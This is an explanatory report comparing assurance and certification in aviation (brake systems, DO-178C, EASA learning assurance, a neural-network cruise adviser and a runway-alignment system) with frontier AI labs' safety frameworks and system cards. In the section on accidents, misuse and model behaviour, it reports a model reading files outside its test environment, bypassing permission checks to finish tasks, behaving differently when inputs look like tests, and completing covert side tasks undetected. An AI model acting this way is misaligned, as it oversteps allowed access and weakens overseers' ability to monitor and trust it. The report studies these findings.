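# Machine Learning Assurance in Safety-Critical Industries and Frontier AI Labs

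## What assurance means in certified industries and in frontier AI labs

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe, together with the evidence and argument it produces. Aviation, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear power all have long-established forms of it. In some of these industries it ends in certification, a formal finding by an authority, or a body acting for it, that a product meets set requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the aim in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* as adequately justifying that the risks are acceptable.

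Since 2023, frontier labs have developed a separate practice. These are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, add protections and publish their findings. Each lab follows its own safety framework, a published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The two practices share many terms but far fewer procedures, and following one product through each is the easiest way to see this.

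### A brake controller, from hazard to certificate

The engineering society SAE International's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* is a worked example of how a manufacturer develops an airliner's wheel brakes. The aircraft is a fictional jet for 300 to 350 passengers, with eight braked wheels. A team from Boeing and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler later rebuilt the example in software, and *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes how the brakes work in detail. The pilot presses a pedal, and a sensor turns the pedal's position into a signal. A computer, the braking system control unit, then works out the command for each wheel and eases the pressure when a wheel starts to skid.

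The work starts with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, loss of all wheel braking is harmless at the gate but could be fatal on a short wet runway. Safety engineers list the hazards, grade each by its worst effect and set a limit on how often it may occur. Loss of all braking on landing must be "extremely remote", which means a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour. Unintended braking of all wheels late in the takeoff run, when the aircraft is going too fast to stop safely, must be rarer still. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer sends the hazard assessment for the brakes to the regulator but can keep many of its other working papers in the company.

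These requirements then change the design. The first version had one control unit and one hydraulic circuit with reserve pressure. A preliminary safety assessment added requirements for two independent pressure sources, a two-channel control unit and several braking modes, so the engineers redesigned the system. In the later designs, if the control unit fails, a valve shuts off the normal circuit and the pedals work a second circuit mechanically. The manual process has limits, though, and Bozzano and colleagues found that one flaw affects more of the candidate designs than SAE's example reports.

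The requirements for the control unit's software come from the system around it. Programmers write code to meet them, and reviewers and testers check the code against them. The rigour of this work depends on the software's design assurance level, which reflects how bad a failure could be. Most makers follow an industry standard, DO-178C, which sets objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows a maker has met them. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one means of compliance, though not the only one. The maker submits some of this evidence to the FAA and must provide the rest on request.

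The next step is a series of signed statements. A designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the FAA has authorised to make findings of compliance, signs a form stating that the engineering data meet the standards; the FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings* explains how. The maker submits a statement that each part it presents for official tests conforms (eCFR, *§ 21.53 Statement of conformity*). For a large airliner, the maker's own test pilot signs a flight test report before the official flight tests begin, under a rule that the repair-station trade association ARSA (2025) reprints. Before the FAA issues any approval, the maker must also sign a statement certifying that it has met every applicable requirement (FAA, *AC 21-51*, 2011). After all tests and inspections, the FAA makes its own finding that the design complies (rule reprinted in ARSA, 2024).

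The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software separately, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings and not in its code.

### A frontier model, from training to system card

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, its safeguards and the reasoning behind its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives a fairly full account of the process. The two names refer to one network with two sets of safeguards.

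Anthropic first trains the network on a large mix of internet text, other datasets and the output of other models, then trains it further to become an assistant whose behaviour should match a written constitution. During training, the company saves snapshots and runs evaluations on them. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and either the developer or an outsider may run it. Some of Anthropic's evaluations use a "helpful-only" variant that lacks the usual safeguards, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question doesn't show whether the model could have answered it.

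Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how a lab uses test scores to reach a decision. Its framework sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or analysis. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop new ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. In a DNA design test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test reliably predicts whether such designs would work in a laboratory. Biology experts who tried the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic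 concluded that the model may cross the lower threshold and treats it as though it does. It judged that the model does not reach the higher threshold because its original ideas are weak and its strategic judgment is poor.

On that basis, Anthropic offers the public Fable 5.1, with classifiers (programs that screen exchanges as they happen) to block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and offers vetted users Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits. Outside testers, including the evaluation group METR, contribute evidence, but Anthropic does most of the testing itself and decides whether to release. It words the summary of its findings as a company ("We have determined"), and no officer signs it. In the same document, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by the model's own misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".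 It went ahead with the release without needing anyone outside the company to accept the new rating first.

### Where the two processes part

Certification assumes that someone can specify the requirements in advance, that the system will operate within known bounds, and that an authority independent of the maker decides whether to certify it.

An applicant for an aircraft certificate must meet the rules in force on the day it applies, plus any special conditions the FAA adds for the project (ARSA, 2024). Under those rules, requirements are set for the aircraft, then its systems, then individual items, and those at each level must satisfy the level above. Labs also set thresholds and the corresponding protections in advance, but they cannot list a model's abilities until they test what training has produced.

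A brake engineer divides a requirement into smaller ones until each is small enough to build, then checks the parts against them. Training a model has no such step. A lab could write that the model shall be able to repair faulty code and shall not be able to break into a server, but it could not build the model part by part to meet that requirement. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and a score to improve, and an automatic procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights to raise the score. Any ability that helps the score may appear, whether or not anybody listed it. Abilities also overlap. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the user means to patch it or exploit it.

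The FAA describes the same break for far smaller networks. A designer cannot derive requirements that describe a trained network, or show that they cover the level above, because at the lowest level the trained network is itself the requirement. Hazard analysis is also harder. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* warns that engineers may miss hazards if the description of a system omits its less obvious functions, and most of a frontier model's description has to wait until after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, records "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company assessed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the top level of cyber ability in its framework, and strengthened its protections accordingly. Safeguards for such a model are therefore based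 on its measured abilities, whereas an aviation system is designed around its hazards.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the implementation met its safety requirements. The failures they describe lie in the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 flight-control software, whose designers had not accounted for a fault in a single sensor. Aviation is therefore weakest at setting the right requirements, which is also the step that frontier labs have the most trouble performing at all.

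A general-purpose model's conditions of use are also hard to define. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its maker gathers evidence, such as certain roads and weather for a driverless car. The brake controller has known runways, a known aircraft and a trained crew. A general-purpose model may serve both a novelist and a hospital, and its developer knows neither. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the usual analysis of environment and hazards hard. They note that AI companies have instead focused on worst cases, such as weapons of mass destruction, without explaining how they chose those cases.

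Labs do set some limits, mostly on who can use a model and for which subjects. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is one example. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before extending access to more defenders. These limits are useful, but a lab can't use a list of forbidden topics to sample the remaining uses in the way a driverless car's maker can gather evidence road by road.

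Certified industries also have an independent authority. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and they or other outside bodies inspect for compliance. AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Anthropic, for example, at first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for its Mythos class and gave only a handful of organizations access. Less than three months later, it released a safeguarded version to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Both decisions may have been right, but the company made both itself.

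Manufacturers in some safety-critical industries do part of the certifying themselves. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without government approval before sale, and the engineer who signs a compliance form for the FAA may work for the manufacturer. Frontier AI labs now face some law, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act. Governments can also interrupt a release. Access to Claude Fable 5 stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Anthropic later restored access, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

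### Accidents, misuse and the model's own behaviour

The word "safety" also covers different dangers in certified industries and in frontier AI labs. One is accidents, where nobody intends harm, such as when a valve sticks or a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug. Another is misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. The third is that the model itself takes a damaging action that neither its user nor its developer asked for.

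Traditional safety engineering mostly addressed accidents. An aviation definition of an external "event", restated by the training firm Sassofia (2023), includes gusts, icing and bird strikes but explicitly excludes sabotage. Specialists in a separate field, security, dealt with attackers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety and security arguments have historically been separate despite efforts to join them.

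Frontier labs started with different concerns. Anthropic's biology thresholds address misuse, and another part of its framework covers AI systems that have wide access, are heavily relied on, and could hide what they do. Testing and monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found small examples. An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, and internal monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, the model got around permission checks to finish a user's task. Bloomfield and Rushby think this emphasis has a drawback. In their view, the safety commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 neglect ordinary error, and a minor fault may become intolerable when millions of people encounter it.

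The older methods have the most trouble with misbehaviour by the model. A model's output can depend on whether the input looks like a test, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it would be for a valve, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The FAA wants engineers to treat any such system as an algorithm and never as a person, so that responsibility stays with the designer. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it helps less with finding the fault.

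### Four questions for every case

The specification for the brakes was a list of unwanted events with a limit on each, while the one for Mythos 5.1 was a set of abilities that would trigger a response. A specification can also be a limit on use or a commitment about procedure. These four kinds of specification support quite different claims about safety.

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing tests is only one part of the case for its safety. They object that AI researchers too often argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with the finished version. A lab can reply that its choices of training data and method are also part of the case, but this works only if the lab can show how those choices affected the model.

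Assurance arrangements differ in who decides and whether they could refuse approval. An outside tester who contributes to a decision has less power than an agency whose finding the law requires. A company that would lose money by waiting is in a different position from either.

An aircraft maker that modifies approved software must analyse the effects of the change and repeat any verification the analysis shows is needed. If the FAA finds a design change extensive enough, the maker must apply for a new certificate under the rule in GPO (2014). The FAA also intends to require fresh assurance for every new version of a trained network, and regards systems that keep learning in service as a matter for research. In a lab, the product around a model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI (2026) amended the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 29, less than four weeks after release,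 to add an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

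## Aviation: approving a small neural network that advises on cruising altitude

*ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, reports that as of 2024 commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Collins Aerospace, a US maker of aircraft electronics, has since worked out with the FAA how a company could get a neural network approved, using as an example a function that could do very little harm.

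### The Recommended Cruise Level function

An airliner's most economical altitude depends on conditions such as its weight and the wind, and usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel. Software can calculate this altitude, but that takes a lot of computing. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network instead. The network computes an output from its inputs through layers of multiplications and additions, using numerical weights set during training. The function suggests an altitude, and the pilots decide whether to fly at it.

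*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the fullest account of the project. All three work for manufacturers, Cofer for Collins, so the paper presents the applicants' view. They explain that Collins and the FAA picked a low-risk function so that they could concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, similarly told a business aviation convention that the function gave pilots nothing new and that the goal was to test the certification path, as Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*. That took more than a year of work with the FAA.

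The FAA and Collins used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a company record a certification question that existing guidance doesn't settle and agree how to settle it. Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. The white paper also described the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings it had used in training. It included test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

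The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, an account of how this new kind of evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The agreed method specifies which evidence will count, but a maker still has to produce that evidence for a finished product, and the FAA still has to accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore go a little further than the agreement does when they conclude that the project showed that new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes".

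The FAA held the network to the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional software, even though the network was a small part of a conventional program and a pilot checked the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise requires the full rigour of the assigned level for any machine-learning part. Otherwise, a maker could lower the burden of proof for a network by surrounding it with more conventional code.

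The network is also easier to check because engineers can compare its answer with a known good one from an existing conventional calculation, for any inputs they choose. No such calculation exists for a network that recognises aircraft in camera images, so people have to label the images. An open question put to a chatbot may have no single correct answer.

### Design assurance levels

The FAA classified the function at design assurance level D. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the US aerospace trade association AIA, describes how makers assign these levels by how critical the software's function is, regardless of the technology inside. The software standard DO-178C requires different work at each of the five levels. For example, the requirement for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, varies by level.

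| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage that DO-178C requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Every decision in the code has gone each way |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a heavy extra load on the crew | Every statement has run |
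| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

A system whose failure could be catastrophic must also meet a numerical limit, usually no more than one such failure in a billion flight hours. A failure of the cruise function is far less serious. If it suggests a poor altitude, the flight burns more fuel or the crew ignores the suggestion.

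### Why DO-178C fits a neural network badly

DO-178C is based on the idea that people write down what software should do and then write code that does it. Suppose one requirement is that the cruise function never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's certified ceiling. In conventional software, a programmer writes a line that compares the recommended altitude with the ceiling. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and the line back to the requirement. If a line has no requirement behind it, the reviewer asks why it is there.

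A neural network has no such line, because training produces its behaviour from examples. What it has learned about ceilings is spread across many weights, each of which also affects other recommendations. Cofer (2023) concluded that the standard's traceability objectives are irrelevant to neural networks, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a particular requirement. A maker can still put conventional code around the network, such as a check that rejects any altitude above the ceiling. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, described this kind of arrangement at the same convention as Ford. In his description, layers of hardware and software around the model detect a fault in it, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

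Structural coverage, which is meant to find code that the tests have missed, also stops working. If a program has a separate branch for flight above 30,000 feet and no test has entered it, the coverage report shows the gap. The engineers then find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or left in code that should not be there. The code that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same arithmetic for every input and has no separate branch for high altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron is used for every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Engineers therefore learn almost nothing from full coverage, which, as Cofer noted, can't reveal unintended behaviour or show that the training data were insufficient.

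DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage at level D, however, so this problem didn't block the cruise function. The project tested whether the FAA would accept new evidence about data, training and performance, but it gives less guidance on what should replace structural coverage at the levels where DO-178C requires it.

Transferring the network to the aircraft creates another difficulty. Engineers train it on powerful computers, using programming languages and tools that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, but on board it runs on a much smaller computer. Unless the engineers strictly control the conversion, the two versions may behave slightly differently.

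People in the field disagree about whether to call such systems unpredictable. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a working group's page at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Ford insists that Collins's network is deterministic, because Collins freezes it after training and verification, and from then on the same input always gives the same output. Ford is right about a frozen network of this kind, but this settles only part of the question, because engineers still can't tell from the weights what the network will do with an input nobody has tried.

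### EASA's answer: learning assurance

EASA started on the problem earlier than the FAA and began with general guidance. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, followed by a series of concept papers that set out what it expects of applicants before binding rules exist. By May 2023, EASA was applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions.

The central idea is learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned, systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also work on inputs it did not see in training (generalisation) and keep working despite small disturbances (robustness). Since reviewers can't trace the weights to requirements, they spend much of the examination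 on the data and the trained model's performance instead.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the aircraft to its systems to individual items, and tests of each level against its requirements run up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main steps. For a function like the cruise adviser, these would go roughly as follows.

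The engineers first set requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the model together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They also define the operational design domain, which for a cruise adviser might be ranges of aircraft weights, altitudes, temperatures and winds.

They then collect data to cover that domain and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing. EASA's objectives require the applicant to set standards for the project's data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and to verify that the data meets them. The applicant must also document every step from raw data to finished model, so that if a fault appears later, investigators can work out which data and training run produced it.

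Training takes place offline, before the network enters service. EASA's early guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. The applicant chooses performance measures and tests the trained model against them on independent data that reflect real operations. If the applicant wants credit for the training process, it must also qualify the training tools. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and focus on the finished model.

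One objective is to provide numerical bounds on how well the model generalises. The simplest come from ordinary statistics. Engineers can run the finished network on *n* new inputs, drawn independently from the conditions of use, and count an answer as wrong if it differs from the reference calculation by more than a set amount. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). With 10,000 inputs, the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many inputs.

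This result limits only the average error, so it allows a few very bad answers. It also holds only if the test inputs are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. If the engineers left out flights in unusually cold air, the bound doesn't cover them, however large *n* is. This is why the data objectives are so important in EASA's scheme. Durand called it hard but manageable to prove that training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry in which an aircraft operates. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to measure generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

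After verifying the trained model, the engineers convert it for the onboard computer. They must document each transformation and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. The existing software and hardware standards then apply through the remaining stages of the W, which end with tests of the whole system. The version on the aircraft stays frozen. If the maker changes the computer that runs it, the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over, and the maker must analyse which objectives it has to meet again. Durand would like a way to update trained models periodically without full recertification, and thinks regulators and industry still have to define one.

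EASA also requires explanations of the model's outputs, suited to their users. Engineers and investigators need technical detail to find faults, while a pilot needs to understand within a few seconds the reason for a recommendation and whether to rely on it. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic.

Even so, EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B, according to its position as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues. It plans to revisit this limit as methods improve. For now, the limit excludes functions where an error could kill people directly.

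### The FAA's objection

The FAA began formal work on machine learning around 2022 and chose to learn from individual projects. It asks applicants to use existing safety processes wherever these work and agrees on new methods case by case, as it did with Collins. It wants to start with advisory functions at level D and move to higher levels as experience grows, and it considers drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights good ways to gain that experience.

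The agency also has doubts about relying on the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that a draft industry standard built around learning assurance puts too much emphasis on how engineers develop a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements:

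- **Precision:** how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build it.
- **Behaviour:** what the model outputs, both for inputs inside its operational design domain (intended behaviour) and for inputs outside it (unintended behaviour).
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation of an output is.
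- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

The FAA expects each applicant to turn these into requirements for its own system and then show that the deployed system meets them. For a cruise adviser, a sensitivity requirement might limit how much the recommended altitude can change when the reported wind shifts by one knot. An engineer can test that on the finished network without knowing how Collins trained it.

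This emphasis makes sense because training depends on the data and often on random starting values, so two teams can follow the same process and end up with different networks. A record of careful work is therefore only indirect evidence about the weights on the aircraft. Ford seems to share the FAA's view. He explained that Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on the safety of the system, regardless of the technology it uses.

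Measurements have a weakness too, because results for precision and expected error cover only the conditions in the data used. To know whether those data are adequate, an inspector has to examine the company's process for collecting and checking them. The FAA partly accepts this by including data completeness in its list, and EASA requires measured performance, robustness and generalisation. The two agencies therefore ask for much of the same evidence, and differ mainly over how much credit a well-run process should earn.

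The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also narrower than the everyday meaning. It covers only what the model does with inputs outside its domain, so a strange answer to an input inside the domain counts as an error. This definition works for a cruise adviser because its makers can state the range of every input, but it would be very hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no such range.

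The FAA has examined the European method with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based systems for aircraft. Their joint project studied a neural network that guides pilots to a runway and could back up GPS in small aircraft. One aim was to assess the W-shaped process as a basis for future FAA policy, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. In flight tests, the system identified runways both inside and outside its training data. The project was research and did not itself lead to an approval.

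Manufacturers mostly want the two agencies to agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may otherwise have to certify the same system twice, and that the cost could rule out machine learning altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects, a common standard, and wider use of the existing agreement under which the US and the EU recognise each other's findings.

### A joint standard, still in draft

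EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on such a standard since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It follows the model of DO-178C, which an international committee wrote and both the FAA and EASA accept. The new standard would sit between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware components, without replacing either.

The committee has limited the first issue of the standard to supervised learning in models that don't adapt in service, at level C or below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. A maker therefore can't use the standard for a function that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying. The presenters described their approach as based on performance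 as well as process, because safety in machine learning depends on meeting thresholds for performance and error. This is partly in line with the FAA's position.

Agreement has taken longer than the committee planned. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31. It plans to publish reports in June 2027 on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its own rules.

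### European rules and language models

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). The proposal applies to data-driven systems that assist people or work with them. It gives technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

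The concept papers have meanwhile advanced faster than the rules. On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge), and what EASA calls Level 3. These AI levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from design assurance levels. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes every decision, so the cruise function would fit there. At Level 2, the system can act by itself while a person oversees it. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026).

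*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a detailed account of the new issue's opening chapters, reports that EASA limits its scope to systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, outside "what can presently be certified". Large language models are within scope, and EASA leaves room for ready-made ones under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance.

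These two positions are compatible if EASA is approving a specific use of a model and not the model in general. An airline could take a general-purpose language model, give it one job and gather evidence for that job. The agenda of an EASA (2025) research event includes Lufthansa's study of such an assistant for troubleshooting. An airline would still have to describe the conditions of use in detail. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. If nobody can trace an output to a rule, the applicant can at least show that the output occurred within declared limits. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds.

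Proposed Issue 03 would also soften the rule that machine learning gets no relief. EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated board at the agency would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum. Collins would have needed evidence of a safety gain to claim the reduction, and the cruise function was never meant to provide one. Showing that its network was a small component would not have been enough.

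### Waiting for the first approvals

EASA's forecasts of a first approval have been optimistic. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said its framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Another report by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, said the first system certified would probably be one that warns pilots when they may overrun a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Daedalean's traffic detection was a candidate for the second. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

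In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI. The list includes concept papers, the proposed rules and research projects, but no certified product. EASA says companies are "already" exploring AI in aircraft, mainly to assist crews, and expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

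## Aviation: a neural network that steers on the runway, and what testing can prove

Collins's cruise adviser is a level D function, and neither EASA's first approvals nor the draft joint standard will cover level A or B. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after it lands, and sets out how a company might argue that the system is safe. Engineers at GE Aerospace and its research partners wrote the paper with FAA sponsorship. They assumed level A, the hardest level, to give themselves a demanding example, and the FAA has not adopted their argument as policy.

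### Three cameras and a very small network

After touchdown, someone has to steer the aircraft's nose onto the runway centreline while the aircraft slows down. GE's system is designed for flights on which the pilots cannot act, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. One camera on the nose and one on each wing photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike those in the training data. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, compares the three sets of estimates, calculates a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

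The team used an existing open-source network and public images from Stanford University. The images come from a flight simulator and were taken by a camera on the right wing of a Cessna Grand Caravan as it moved along a single runway. The network's creators kept it simple so that they could analyse it with a verification tool. They cropped out the sky, removed the colour and shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels. The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by the two outputs. If the first layer holds the 128 pixels, as its size suggests, the network has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers.

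The creators trained one version on 179,327 images from all lighting conditions, with 26,396 more for testing. They trained four other versions on one lighting condition each. The table gives each version's error, which combines the squared errors in distance and angle. Paul and colleagues give no unit, so a reader can't convert the figures into metres from the centreline.

| Training images | Error in the afternoon | Error in the morning | Error in overcast | Error at night |
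|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning only | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast only | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The version trained on all conditions does better at night than the version trained only on night images, and the team takes that version's results as a sign that it generalises. But its error at night is still nearly six times its error in overcast. These errors are averages, and for a steering system the few worst images matter most. Every test image shows the same simulated runway from the same wing as the training images, so the results don't cover another airport, a dirty lens, or the nose and left-wing cameras that the design calls for.

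### From wrong steering to an unfamiliar image

The hazard assessment starts with the whole system and works down, as it does for an airliner's brakes. The system may stop steering or steer wrongly, and the team rated both failures catastrophic, whether or not a person could override the autopilot.

Misleading figures can cause wrong steering, and they can come from what engineers call a robustness failure. For example, the network may miscalculate the angle because the camera picture is noisy, tilted or slightly stretched in a way that the training data did not include. Missing figures can cause a loss of steering. If a mechanic replaces or recalibrates a camera, its images may differ from the training data. The filter then correctly rejects them, which leaves the network with no input.

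The network may also give a wrong answer for an image that looks normal and passes the filter, because it never trained on one quite like it. Paul and colleagues call this "acceptable" behaviour for a network, since nobody expects one to be right every time, but they still count it as a failure condition because it can cause wrong steering.

The team then wrote sample requirements to address these failures. The training data must include all known "non-adversarial" variations that could affect the output, which excludes deliberate interference such as misleading marks painted on the runway. The flight management system must also announce a failure when all three networks disagree with one another for ten cycles in a row. But if two networks make the same mistake, this alarm does not go off, and the correct network may be outvoted. The team presents the three networks as a simple illustration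 and notes that there are other ways to catch such errors.

### The Overarching Properties

DO-178C fits neural networks badly, so the team built its argument on the Overarching Properties instead. These grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015 to find a simpler basis for approving aircraft systems. The final version, set out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), consists of intent, correctness and innocuity. The idea is that any product with all three properties deserves approval. Nobody can be certain that a product has them, so its maker has to argue from evidence that it does.

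A product has intent if its written requirements correctly and completely record what its stakeholders need, including safety engineers and regulators. The GE team extends this to the training data, which must suit the conditions the aircraft can be expected to meet and contain no wrong or malicious examples. The team's own sample requirements would fail the test of intent, because they require the networks to give the angle to the centreline but omit the distance from it.

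Correctness means that the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. The team would check the network once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The people who check it would use data that the developers had neither trained on nor seen. Otherwise, the developers might tune the network to pass the check.

Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by its specification has no unacceptable effect on safety. A reviewer can't pick out such parts in a neural network, so Paul and colleagues ask engineers to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and show that a requirement deals with each one, either in the network or in the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete, nothing in the network can do unacceptable harm.

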